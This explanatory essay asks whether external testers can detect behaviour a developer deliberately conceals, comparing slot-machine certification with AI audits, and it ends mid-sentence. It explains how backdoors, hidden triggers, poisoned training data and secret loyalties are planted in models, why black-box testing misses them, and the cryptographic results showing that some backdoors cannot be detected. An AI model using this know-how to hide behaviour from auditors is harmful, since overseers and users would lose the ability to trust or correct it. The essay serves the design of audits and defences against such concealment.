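# Can external testers catch behavior a developer deliberately conceals?

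## What a tester can see and what can be hidden

External testers examine products that other organizations built. Laboratories test slot machines before casinos may install them, lotteries hire outsiders to check the programs that draw winning numbers, and a few organizations now examine AI models made by other companies. Most of the time, testers are looking for faults that the developer would be glad to hear about. Behavior that someone at the developer added deliberately and wants to hide is harder to find.

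Concealed behavior is hard to catch largely because the developer knows what a test looks like. Tests come in recognizable forms, such as a fixed driving cycle or a published set of questions, and a developer who can tell a test from ordinary use can build a system that behaves well only when tested. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software recognized the laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. AI developers can do something similar. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer who knows the test cases can change a model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

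### Mistakes, company policy and lone insiders

A tester's chances of catching bad behavior depend a good deal on whether someone put it there deliberately. Often it is unintended. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. The tests miss the problem by accident. An unintended flaw does not change to evade new tests, and the developer will usually help look for it, so running more tests of more kinds is a reasonable remedy.

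When the company itself conceals behavior as a matter of policy, it controls the tester's usual sources of information. It chooses which version to submit, which documents to hand over and which employees to make available for interview. The number of people involved makes this kind of concealment vulnerable to exposure. Engineers have to build the hidden behavior and managers have to approve it, which leaves messages and logs behind, and any of those people may talk.

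A lone insider deceives the developer as well as the tester, so the company's statements about its product are sincere but wrong. Unlike a company with a policy of concealment, it will open its records willingly, but they may contain little evidence. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes insiders by rank. Senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. Junior researchers work directly with the training data and the model, and draw less attention than executives. A chief executive who subverts a model without telling the staff falls between a lone insider and a company with a policy of concealment, because the act has the company's authority but most of the company doesn't know about it. Insiders can also work for the operator that runs the machines or the regulator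 that approves them.

An audit that catches carelessness may not catch fraud. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and state what each would miss. At the second level, auditors spend months with internal documents and staff and can expect to catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The third level would catch most concealment, and auditors start by assuming that the company is trying to cheat only at the fourth. Brundage and colleagues judged that neither the third nor the fourth level was feasible when they wrote.

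### Levels of access

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone testing a slot machine can play it, perhaps through a very long run of automated games, and compare the payouts with the odds the maker has declared. With a language model, the tester sends prompts and reads the replies. Casper and colleagues compare this to judging software without being able to read or modify its source code.

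White-box access lets the tester look inside as well. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) allows the state's laboratory to dismantle a slot machine and destroy electronic components to evaluate it fully. A tester with this kind of access to a language model can read its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and watch the internal signals a prompt triggers. The tester may also be able to train the model a little further to see whether dormant abilities surface.

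Process access covers how the developer made the system. Nevada's legislature found, in *NRS 463.670* (2022), that inspecting gaming devices is much easier when inspectors can see components before assembly and examine the methods of manufacture. For a language model, the equivalent is access to the training data, training code, training logs, meeting minutes and staff. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. It can reveal things that questioning the model does not. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box audits mostly missed a loyalty that the researchers had planted, while monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned samples.

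The labels for levels of access are not standard. Many audits fall between black-box and white-box, with "gray-box" access to some internal signals but not to the full weights. The glossary of Brundage and colleagues counts training data as part of white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code but typically not the data. Two audit reports can therefore both mention white-box access but rest on quite different evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also suggests ranking levels of access by how close they bring the auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving cost aside. The paper still treats black-box access as the minimum, because it yields evidence about the particular system under audit that records of the system's development cannot replace.

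### Backdoors, triggers and keys

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only on inputs its planter can recognize or produce. The input or condition that activates it is the trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally unless the trigger is present, in which case it produces the output the attacker chose.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on data it has held back, and the model does well. But the firm has built in a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. The firm can now sell that change to applicants. The altered digits are the trigger, and the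 backdoor key is the secret the firm uses to work out which alteration will succeed for any given application.

A trigger doesn't have to be something a user types. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, allows for "computational conditions" as well as input patterns. Banerjee and Aarne describe a coding model that detects from context that it is working on US government software and then introduces subtle vulnerabilities. People who plant backdoors commonly do so by adding poisoned examples to the training data. Someone who controls the training procedure or can edit the finished model can also install a backdoor in other ways.

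A secret loyalty may not need a trigger. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a particular actor, such as an executive at an AI company, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Unlike a backdoor, which plainly changes very few answers, such a loyalty could slightly affect a great many. A tester would then see its effects constantly but have trouble telling them from ordinary variation.

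### Source code, compiled programs and weights

Slot machines and lottery systems run conventional software. A programmer writes source code, which other programmers can read, and a compiler translates it into a compiled program, a separate file of machine instructions that the device executes. A tester who has read every line of the source has not examined the file that runs, and that file can contain behavior that does not appear in the source. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes backdoors that an attacker inserts while compiling or exporting an AI model, so a review of the source will not find them.

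Testers use hashes to keep track of files. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026), for example, refer to the signature of regulated software under SHA-1, one such formula. If a program on the casino floor has the same hash as the program in the laboratory, the tester can normally treat the two as the same file. The match does not show whether that file contains a backdoor, because the formula computes a hash for any file.

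The random number generator, or RNG, is the part of a game that picks the outcomes. Many RNGs are formulas that start from a number called the seed and compute each new value from the one before, so the same formula and seed always give the same sequence. Nevada's regulation defines randomness as "the observed unpredictability and absence of pattern" in a set of events. A sequence can meet that definition for every player and every statistical test, yet someone who knows the seed can still commit fraud by calculating future results.

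People can review the code used to train a language model, but the model's behavior isn't written there. Training code is a procedure for adjusting the weights until the model's outputs fit the training data, and nobody writes the weights themselves. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with conventional software, in which developers write explicit instructions that determine what the system does. If a programmer hides a rigged payout in a slot machine's source code, a careful reviewer can find the lines responsible. The equivalent in a language model might be a slight shift across millions of weights, none of which means anything by itself. The training code could contain nothing malicious if someone poisoned the data instead. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights.

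White-box access to a language model gives a tester less information than source access to a slot machine does, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. Researchers have tools for probing weights, but how much those tools can reveal is disputed.

### How much random testing can miss

Some simple arithmetic shows what a tester with black-box access is up against. Suppose that a trigger is present in a fraction p of the inputs from which the tester draws. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, n of them all miss it with probability

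(1 − p)^n

If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the trigger, the chance of missing it every time is still about 90% after 100,000 tests. It falls to about 5% after three million tests, which take about five weeks at one test per second.

Srivastava rearranges the formula to show that a tester needs about ln(1/η)/p tests to keep the chance of a miss below η. For 95% detection, that is roughly 3/p, so a trigger that appears in one input in a thousand requires 2,996 tests, and 99% detection requires 4,606. By the same rule, if n random tests find nothing, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the trigger is present in fewer than about 3/n of such inputs. After 100,000 clean tests, a trigger that appears once in 34,000 inputs could still be present.

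These figures somewhat overstate the tester's chances. The fraction p describes the test inputs, and the planter chooses the trigger with those inputs in mind. Srivastava therefore distinguishes how often a trigger appears in testing from how often it appears in use, since the first rate can be tiny while the second is large. A planter can also require several conditions at once, as Banerjee and Aarne note. If two independent conditions each hold in one test in a thousand, both hold in one test in a million.

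The tester also has to recognize the concealed behavior when it appears. If a backdoored coding model responds to its trigger by writing a subtle security flaw of the kind ordinary models write by accident, the tester may happen to enter the trigger and see nothing odd in the answer.

A tester who suspects what the trigger looks like can do far better than the formula for random inputs suggests. But this requires some hint of where to look, and a careful developer will not leave one. Srivastava proves that if the triggering inputs are scattered at random among all possible inputs, no strategy for choosing m tests, even one that adapts to earlier answers, has more than an m × p chance of hitting one.

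Someone who plants a backdoor can use a secret to make p so small that this kind of testing is hopeless. For example, the backdoor might open only when the input contains a particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such numbers, so a tester who tried a billion every second for a century would have roughly one chance in 10^20 of finding the right one. Someone who knows the number would succeed on the first attempt. To discover a backdoor like this, a tester has to look inside the system or at how the developer made it.

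### Four views and four questions

Four fields take different views of what testing can achieve against a developer who conceals behavior. Gaming regulators, such as Nevada's, rely on reading the source code and then checking that casino machines still run the code the laboratory approved. Cryptographers, following Goldwasser and colleagues, hold that some backdoors are undetectable by any feasible test, in certain cases even if the tester has the complete model and its training data. AI auditors such as Casper and colleagues hold that audits have had too little access, and that white-box and process access allow far more scrutiny than black-box access alone. Software engineers prefer verifying each step that turned the source code into the finished program to searching the finished program for something hidden.

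They part on four questions:

- Do the cryptographers' proofs, which concern particular ways of building and training a model, apply to the models that people actually use?
- Is the system that passed the test the same one that the public gets?
- Can an outsider check a training run as engineers check a software build, by repeating it and comparing the results?
- Can a certificate be worth anything if one of the people behind it, at the developer, the laboratory or the regulator, is dishonest?

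## Why gaming regulators trust source inspection and field checks

A dishonest programmer can easily hide a backdoor in a slot machine from testers who only play it. The programmer could make the machine pay a jackpot after a particular sequence of bets, and testers who didn't know the sequence would almost never enter it. If players can bet between one and five credits and the sequence is twelve bets long, there are 5^12 possible sequences, or about 244 million. An employee of Nevada's gaming regulator rigged machines in much this way in the 1990s. The backdoor is far easier to find by reading the source code, because the machine has to compare recent bets with a stored list, and the lines that do this serve no purpose in an honest game.

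Gaming regulators back up source review and checks on casino machines with licensing rules and sworn statements, which add penalties for lying.

In Nevada, a private laboratory on the state's register tests and certifies a new slot machine, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board reviews the results and can run tests of its own. Two documents govern most of this process: the August 2026 revision of the Board's Regulation 14, and Technical Standard 1, which opens the Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026). Many other jurisdictions start from the standards of Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private company that has tested gaming devices since 1989. Its standard for slot machines, GLI-11 (GLI, 2016), was still current in August 2026.

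### What counts as the program, and who may write it

Regulators first have to decide which software to examine. Under Regulation 14, a control program is any software that "affects the result of a wager by determining win or loss". That covers the RNG and the software that turns its numbers into reel symbols, checks for a win and pays prizes. It also covers the software that keeps the machine's accounts, any operating system written for gaming devices, and the software that verifies all the rest. Graphics, sound and animation are excluded unless a player needs them to understand the game. The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO) uses a very similar list in its *Casino Electronic Gaming Devices and Gaming Systems Minimum Technical Standards*.

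Leaving out the artwork makes the review manageable, but whether a file counts as artwork depends on what its code does. A reviewer who relied on the manufacturer's classification could miss a payout routine inside an animation file. GLI's *Composite Submission Requirements Document* (2020) reduces this risk by calling for all the source code of the submitted software, along with link maps, which show how the compiled program's parts fit together.

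Nevada also controls who writes the code. Anyone who designs or programs a control program for use in the state needs a license, except independent contractors who work for a licensed manufacturer. The manufacturer must review a contractor's code before submitting it and keep a record for five years of which contractor worked on what. The state can order a contractor to apply for a finding of suitability. If the contractor fails, every licensed manufacturer must stop dealing with them, and the state will not approve new machines that contain their code. It can also withdraw approval from older machines that contain it. A programmer caught planting a backdoor therefore risks their whole career in the industry.

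The program must also meet a payout standard. For every bet a player can make, the machine must in theory return at least 75% of the money wagered, and the manufacturer must be able to demonstrate the percentage mathematically. For example, a simplified machine with three reels of 20 stops each has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 equally likely combinations. If the prizes across all 8,000 add up to 7,200 units for one-unit bets, the theoretical payout is 7,200/8,000, or 90%. A computer can go through every combination in a moment, so the laboratory doesn't need to estimate the payout by playing.

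The calculation is useful only if the odds don't change. Regulation 14 therefore requires every possible outcome to be available at the start of each play, and it forbids a machine to change any of its functions based on how much money it has actually kept. For example, a machine that has just paid a large jackpot may not reduce later payouts to make up for it.

### Reading and compiling the source

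GLI wants source code that is final, complete and commented well enough for an outsider to follow. Each module should carry an edit history showing who changed it, when and why. Source access is now a more explicit requirement for online gaming too. Under draft rules for online systems from GLI (2026), operators and suppliers should give the laboratory access to source code, among other things. The same passage in the previous version, from GLI (2020), mentions a test environment but not source code.

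In Ontario, AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* gives the clearest account of what the reviewer should look for. The reviewer follows the code from the moment the game calls the RNG to the moment it settles the outcome. In a game of pure chance, the RNG's result alone must decide the outcome, and "no other routines may exist that modify the outcome" or bypass the RNG. The reviewer must also account for every other use of the RNG, such as shuffling cards or picking a bonus. The program may not contain "any code that can affect the proper operation of the software", such as cheats and "Easter eggs" (features that programmers sometimes hide in their work). Under GLI-11, the player's screen and panel may likewise have no "hidden or undocumented touch points or buttons" that affect play.

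A reviewer who followed these instructions would find the twelve-bet backdoor, because somewhere between the RNG and the payout the program would replace a losing result with a winning one. A more skillful programmer might disguise the backdoor as a mistake, such as an arithmetic error that occurs at only one bet size. The standards list what reviewers must look for but give no figures for how often they catch deliberately disguised code. The reviewer may also have ties to the manufacturer, because AGCO accepts reviews from people the supplier authorizes as well as from accredited laboratories, as long as those people had no direct part in developing the machine.

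Once the reviewer is satisfied with the source code, the laboratory has to confirm that the program in the machine was compiled from it. In GLI's example, the manufacturer sends the source code and compiled copies of three programs. One generates random numbers, one runs the game, and one is a test program that collects numbers for statistical analysis. GLI compiles the source independently and takes a hash of each resulting file. If the hashes match those of the manufacturer's copies, the files GLI received were compiled from the source it reviewed. GLI can also watch the manufacturer compile the program and take the hashes during the process.

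GLI reads the source of the test program to confirm that it draws numbers the same way as the game. Otherwise, a manufacturer could supply a test program that produced flawless random numbers by another method while the game used a rigged one.

Two compilations of the same source may not match, even when nobody has tampered with them. In an earlier edition of its submission rules, GLI (2016) noted that a compiler may write the date and time into the file, and left it to the manufacturer to provide a way to resolve the differences. The 2020 edition also accepts programs that are "functionally identical" by an agreed method. Nevada similarly requires the laboratory to attest that the source it reviewed "successfully produced materially identical software to the production software tested". Someone then has to judge which differences matter, and it is easier to hide something in a file with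 a few harmless differences than in one that matches exactly. Software engineers have developed reproducible builds to remove this kind of doubt.

The laboratory may also depend on the manufacturer's tools. The 2016 edition calls for the manufacturer to provide any utilities needed to compile the program. If the manufacturer had rigged the compiler to add a hidden routine, the laboratory's compiled copy would contain the same routine and the hashes would match.

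The laboratory's final report for Nevada lists the SHA-1 hash of each relevant file as it would appear after installation. The laboratory must also report any change to the program that the manufacturer failed to mention. It signs a statement, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of its knowledge and belief the machine meets the state's requirements.

### Testing the random number generator

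The laboratory also collects a large sample of the RNG's output and tests it statistically. The most common test is the chi-squared test, which compares how often each outcome occurred, O, with how often it should have occurred, E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The sum covers all possible outcomes. If it is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the RNG favors some outcomes over others. Technical Standard 1 requires the random selection process to pass at 95% confidence. A perfect RNG fails such a test about once in 20 attempts, so one failure is weak evidence of bias. GLI-11 uses a 99% confidence level for its tests taken together.

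These tests can detect very small biases. For a game that draws five numbers from 1 to 49, with repeats allowed, GLI's example sample is 51 million draws. That makes 255 million numbers, so each of the 49 should come up about 5.2 million times. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 2,300. A number that came up half a percent too often would appear about 26,000 extra times, more than ten times the usual variation. Some games need even more data. According to the 2016 submission rules, GLI may require hundreds of millions of draws, which can take manufacturers months to collect.

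Laboratories use several tests because each detects a different fault. An RNG that repeatedly counted from 1 to 49 would produce each number equally often, so its chi-squared total would be close to zero. A serial correlation test, which measures links between successive numbers, would expose the pattern. GLI-11 also lists a runs test, which checks for suspicious streaks, and several others.

An RNG can pass all of these tests and still be predictable, even to someone who has never seen the seed. The Mersenne Twister, a widely used RNG, passes the well-known Diehard tests, yet anyone who records 624 of its full outputs in a row can calculate every later one. Eddie Tipton, who rigged several American lottery draws, also relied on numbers that looked random but that he could predict.

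Cryptographers design RNGs whose output outsiders cannot distinguish from true randomness with any feasible test. These RNGs do not protect against a developer who has kept a copy of the seed.

Regulators therefore set separate rules for unpredictability. The US federal rules for tribal bingo-style gaming, as FindLaw reproduces them, require an RNG to be unpredictable and forbid starting it in a way that repeats an earlier series. Under GLI-11, an ordinary RNG must change its internal state between games. GLI-11 also describes a cryptographic RNG, which regulators may require and which should withstand a skilled attacker who has read its source code. Such an RNG must not take its seed from the time alone. If a machine took its seed from a millisecond clock, an attacker who knew the day it did so could try all 86.4 million possibilities on an ordinary computer.

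Nevada will tighten its own rule for software RNGs on January 1, 2027. In machines approved before then, the RNG must not start from a fixed seed and must keep generating numbers at least 100 times a second on average, even when nobody is playing, so the result depends on exactly when the player presses the button. This prevents ordinary players from predicting the result, but not someone who has worked out the RNG's internal state and can time the press precisely. Software RNGs in machines approved from that date must be cryptographically secure and pass a recognized collection of statistical tests. Ontario has required cryptographically strong RNGs in newly developed control programs since July 2020.

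One condition in Nevada's definition is that the RNG "satisfies the next-bit test", which means that no feasible method, given all the bits so far, can predict the next one noticeably better than chance. Despite the name, a laboratory cannot run this test on a sample of numbers. Cryptographers argue for the property from the design of the algorithm, and the laboratory reads the source to confirm that the program uses a recognized algorithm correctly.

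The reviewer also has to find out where the seed comes from. Ontario's rule requires that nobody be able to predict future values, even from the RNG's initial state. Taken literally, no formula can satisfy this by itself, since anyone with the initial state can run the same formula. The machine has to keep mixing in outside randomness, such as electrical noise, which AGCO also requires. So although the RNG seems to be the part of the machine best suited to statistical testing, the defense against a dishonest developer still comes mainly from reading the code.

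### Working models, sworn statements and field tests

The Board can also examine the physical machine. It may ask for up to two working models, which its laboratory can take apart, and it may require the manufacturer to supply special equipment or pay for an independent expert. In *Getting Started*, its guide for manufacturers, GLI asks for the memory locations of the RNG, its seed and the pay combinations, with instructions for changing the values there. An engineer can use these to set up a rare event such as a jackpot, instead of waiting for it to happen by chance, and watch how the machine handles it.

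After its evaluation, the Board's laboratory writes a report that explains how the machine operates, without recommending whether to approve it. The manufacturer has 15 business days to return the report, either certifying under penalty of perjury that the explanation is correct or correcting it and certifying the new version. A manufacturer that knowingly leaves a hidden feature out of the explanation is therefore lying under oath. But the manufacturer certifies only "to the best of its knowledge", so it can sign in good faith if a lone programmer has deceived it as well as the regulator.

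The Board may also order a field test, in which customers play the machine in a working casino for up to 180 days. The manufacturer may not modify the machine during the test without written approval, and neither the manufacturer nor the casino may play it. A field test can reveal faults that appear only under real conditions, but it is a poor way to check whether the machine pays out what it should.

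This is because individual results vary so much. Most plays lose the whole bet and a few win a great deal. Suppose that each play costs one unit and that the standard deviation of the payout, which measures this variation, is 10 units. After n plays, the average payout has a standard error of

10 / √n

If the machine pays two percentage points less than it should, the player loses an extra 0.02 units on an average play. For that shortfall to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, n must be

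(2 × 10 / 0.02)² = 1,000,000

Halving the shortfall quadruples the number of plays. The times below assume that one machine plays ten games a minute without stopping.

| Change in payout | Plays for two standard errors | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 million | 69 days |
| 1 point | 4 million | 9 months |
| 0.5 points | 16 million | 3 years |
| 0.1 points | 400 million | 76 years |

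Even with a million plays, a tester would detect a two-point shortfall only about half the time, because the measured payout is as likely to fall above the threshold as below it. Detecting the shortfall 95% of the time at the same threshold takes about 3.3 million plays. One machine running nonstop at this rate for 180 days would complete 2.6 million. A backdoor that paid an accomplice 10,000 units once in every ten million plays would change the average by only 0.1 points, which would be practically undetectable in the payout figures. A reviewer could find either change by reading the source code.

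Technical Standard 1 includes an automatic payout check for machines that involve skill. Every 10,000 games, the machine compares its actual payout with the theoretical one, and it stops play if they differ by more than four points in three checks in a row. With a standard deviation of 10, the standard error after 10,000 games is ten points. If each check covered only the latest 10,000 games, an unrigged machine would miss by more than four points about 69% of the time, and three misses in a row would be common. The rule can work if a game's results vary much less or if the machine averages over a longer history.

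### Checking machines on the casino floor

Approval covers a particular program, so the regulator needs a way to tell whether the machine in a casino still runs it. Technical Standard 1 requires the machine to check itself every time someone restarts it, resets the game or opens the door. Before play can resume, the machine must use a hash to confirm that its programs, data and graphics are "authentic copies of the approved components". It must not run a control program that fails the check, and it must search any rewritable storage for programs or data that should not be there. When a central server supplies the games, the server must check its control programs at least once every 24 hours and log the results.

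A self-check works well against a damaged file or a casino employee who swaps one file for another. It offers less protection against rigged checking software, which could display the expected hash whatever was in the machine. Nevada guards against this by treating the checking software as part of the control program, so the laboratory reads its source too. It also requires the machine to protect that software from alteration.

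Inspectors can also ask for a hash on demand and compare it with the one in the laboratory's report. GLI-11 requires machines to allow this kind of independent check through "a means for field verification of the software". A manufacturer can build the check into the game software, provide a port for an inspector's device or make the storage removable so that the inspector can read it elsewhere. Removing the storage is the most reliable option, because the inspector no longer depends on the machine to report its own contents. The rules require machines to make these checks possible, but they do not ensure that inspectors carry them out.

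Some checks are also easier to fool than others. In Ontario, machines must be able to show either a cryptographic hash or a cyclic redundancy check, a simpler calculation for detecting accidental errors. Someone who deliberately alters a file can easily adjust it to give the same redundancy check. Nevada relies on SHA-1, which is much stronger, but in 2017 researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A manufacturer who did this with a game program could submit one version and ship the other.

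Nevada's machines must also support HMAC SHA-1, a variant that includes a secret or freshly chosen key in the calculation. An inspector can pick a new key on the spot and run the calculation on both the machine's software and the laboratory's copy. If the two files differ, the results will almost certainly differ too, even if the files have the same ordinary SHA-1 hash. But if the reviewer missed a backdoor, every machine will contain it and still pass, because the laboratory's copy contains it too.

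Programs also change after approval. Any change to a control program counts as a modification, and only a licensed manufacturer with prior written approval may make one. In an emergency, the Board's chair can approve a change orally to stop cheating or a malfunction, but the manufacturer must then apply in writing within 15 days. GLI tests and certifies every modification again, and asks for the source code of the whole program, not just the part that changed. This prevents a manufacturer from reporting only a small correction while making other changes.

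A manufacturer or distributor that learns an approved machine no longer meets the requirements has three business days to tell the Board in writing. A company that deliberately planted a backdoor would presumably keep quiet. The reporting rule is more useful against a lone insider, because the rest of the company has a legal reason to report the problem if they discover it. The Board's chair can revoke approval if the machine doesn't operate as the manufacturer certified, and the revocation stays in effect during an appeal.

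### Why the method suits gaming

Source inspection works for slot machines partly because the control program is fairly small. Its main job is to turn random numbers into prizes according to a fixed table, so reviewers can hope to understand all of it and ask why each part is there. A routine that examines a player's previous bets stands out because the game doesn't need one.

People can also specify a gaming machine's correct behavior in advance. The paytable, reel arrangement and odds determine what the machine should do in every case, so the reviewer can compare the code with an exact description. Nobody has a comparable description for a language model, where many different answers to a question may be acceptable and a slightly worse answer may be an innocent mistake.

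Regulators can also check the money, which doesn't require anyone to understand the program. Technical Standard 1 requires machines to keep running totals of what players bet, what the machine pays out and the jackpots that attendants pay by hand. The machine must be able to send these totals to a separate monitoring system, and it must keep a full history of at least the last ten games. If a backdoor pays jackpots, someone has to collect the money, and a casino that is losing more than it should has a strong reason to investigate the winners.

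A casino has less reason to complain about a machine that pays players too little, and no single player could detect a two-point shortfall. But a regulator can detect underpayment too, by adding up the results of many machines. A hundred identical machines, each in constant play at ten games a minute, would reach a million plays in about 17 hours.

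## Why cryptographers say some backdoors cannot be found

A backdoor in a slot machine needs extra lines of code, and a reviewer who reads all of the source can ask what those lines are for. In some machine-learning models, a backdoor leaves no such clue. In the loan example of Goldwasser and colleagues, the bank could read all the model's weights, study all the training data and run any feasible test, and still do practically no better than guess whether the firm that trained the model had planted a backdoor.

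Cryptographers reach conclusions like this by reduction. They show that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also do something experts have failed to do for decades, such as forge a digital signature. If that second task is infeasible, so is detecting the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main theorems in this way. The first applies to every kind of classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but only against testers with black-box access. The second covers only one simple kind of model and holds even when testers can see the whole model.

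### What "undetectable" means

The definition starts with Train, the honest training procedure the bank asked for. Train takes past applications labeled with the correct decisions and returns a classifier h, which outputs +1 (approve) or −1 (reject) for any application x. Train uses random numbers, so two runs on the same data normally produce different classifiers.

A dishonest firm replaces Train with two procedures of its own. Backdoor takes the same data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key. Activate takes an application x and the key, and returns an altered application x′ that is very close to x but gets the opposite decision:

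h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

To define undetectability, imagine that someone flips a coin, runs Train on heads and Backdoor on tails, and hands the resulting classifier to a tester. The tester has to say which procedure produced it. The tester's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

advantage = | Pr[tester answers "backdoored" for h̃] − Pr[tester answers "backdoored" for h] |

A tester with advantage a can guess correctly with probability 1/2 + a/2. The backdoor is undetectable if every feasible tester has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other fixed power of n as the security parameter n (roughly, the key length) grows. For example, 2^−n is negligible, and at n = 128 it is about 3 × 10^−39.

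There are two main versions of the definition:

- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the advantage is negligible for every feasible tester with black-box access.
- It is white-box undetectable if the advantage is negligible even for feasible testers with white-box access to the complete classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for testers who see only averages, such as the overall error rate. The bank gets roughly this information when it scores the model on applications it has held back.

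The definition covers every feasible tester, including one who knows how Backdoor works and lacks only the key. Earlier researchers usually called a backdoor undetectable because it evaded the detection tools of the day, but someone could later build a tool that detected it. A backdoor that meets the formal definition also evades tools not yet invented.

### Triggers that only the keyholder can produce

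A backdoor triggered by a secret 128-bit number is enough to defeat black-box testers. But if the model stores the number, anyone who inspects the model can find it, and anyone who sees an input that triggers the backdoor can reuse that input.

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid both problems with digital signatures, which phones use to check that a software update comes from its maker. The signer uses a secret signing key to compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone can use the linked public verification key to check that the signature fits the message. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many messages of their choice.

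The backdoored classifier in the first theorem contains a verification key. It gives the same answer as the original classifier on every input except those that carry a valid signature. On those, the holder of the signing key decides the answer.

To see why a black-box tester cannot detect this, suppose that some feasible tester had advantage a.

1. As long as none of the tester's inputs carries a valid signature, the two classifiers give identical answers, so the tester has nothing to go on.
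2. With probability at least a, the tester must therefore enter an input that carries a valid signature.
3. A forger could let the tester loose on the original classifier, check each input with the public verification key and keep the first valid signature. The forger would succeed with probability at least a, without the signing key.

If forging signatures is infeasible, a must be negligible. The argument doesn't depend on how the firm trained the original classifier, so the theorem covers every training procedure. But the inputs must be long enough to hold a signature. One common scheme produces 512-bit signatures, which would not fit into the last digits of a loan amount.

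White-box access only partly helps the bank. Someone who reads the model may notice that it checks signatures, which a loan classifier without a backdoor would not need to do. But they still cannot find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. The bank could therefore have good reason to suspect a backdoor but no way to trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues thought a firm might be able to disguise the signature check as well, but they did not prove it.

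### Why captured examples do not help

The signature backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that examples of triggering inputs do not help anyone make new ones. The definition compares two attackers who both have the backdoored classifier. The first can also ask the keyholder to alter inputs so that they trigger the backdoor, as many times as time allows. Each attacker tries to produce two very similar inputs that the classifier labels differently, and the first may not reuse the keyholder's altered inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every feasible attacker with access to the keyholder, some feasible attacker without it does at least as well, apart from a negligible difference.

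The definition has to be a comparison because ordinary classifiers also make mistakes that an attacker can exploit. Even in a model with no backdoor, an attacker may find an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. A definition that required the attacker to always fail would therefore be too strict.

The proof is another reduction. If the first attacker's new input carried a valid signature, the attacker would have forged that signature. Otherwise, the input is an ordinary adversarial example, which the second attacker could also have found by generating a fresh pair of keys, putting the new verification key into a copy of the model and acting as the keyholder.

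In the bank example, this means investigators who intercepted a thousand doctored applications could not learn from them how to doctor another. They could still present the suspicious approvals to a court as evidence.

The first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can calculate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. A modern cryptographic hash is a good candidate, since computing a file's fingerprint takes an instant but nobody knows a practical way to construct a file with a given fingerprint. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. John Rompel showed in 1990 that secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do.

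If one-way functions did not exist, almost all of modern cryptography would fail, but a bank with black-box access would be no better able to find the backdoor. The firm could go back to using a secret number as the trigger, which is just as hard to guess whether or not one-way functions exist. The assumption that they exist matters when someone reads the model or captures a triggering input.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

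The second theorem leaves a white-box tester nothing to notice. It concerns Random Fourier Features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method draws a large batch of random numbers, which define many wave-shaped functions of the input. Training leaves these functions alone and only chooses how much weight to give each one. The classifier's answer is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

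Here gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from the bell curve, one for each entry of x, while bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 and wᵢ is a trained weight.

In the theorem, the dishonest firm runs this method faithfully on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers gᵢ. If we picture each gᵢ as a point in space, untampered points form a round, fuzzy cloud. Tampered points form a cloud that looks the same but consists of thin, evenly spaced layers, which are visible only along one secret direction. Cryptographers call this pattern Gaussian pancakes. The secret direction is the backdoor key, and a small change to an application along it reverses the classifier's decision.

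The finished classifier has the same layout and number of weights as an honestly trained one, so a reviewer has no suspicious component to find. The bank may even see the random numbers. It then has to decide whether a sample of numbers is as random as it looks, much as a gaming laboratory does when it tests a random number generator.

Suppose the bank had a feasible test that could tell the two kinds of classifier apart. Someone with a batch of numbers of unknown origin could use them to complete the training and then run the test on the resulting classifier. That classifier would be exactly what an honest firm produces if the numbers came from the bell curve, and exactly what the dishonest firm produces if they came from the pancakes. The test would therefore also show whether the numbers came from the bell curve or the pancakes.

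Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, had already shown that this is hard, provided that certain older problems are. They defined a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Each sample consists of a list y of d numbers from the bell curve and a single number z, where

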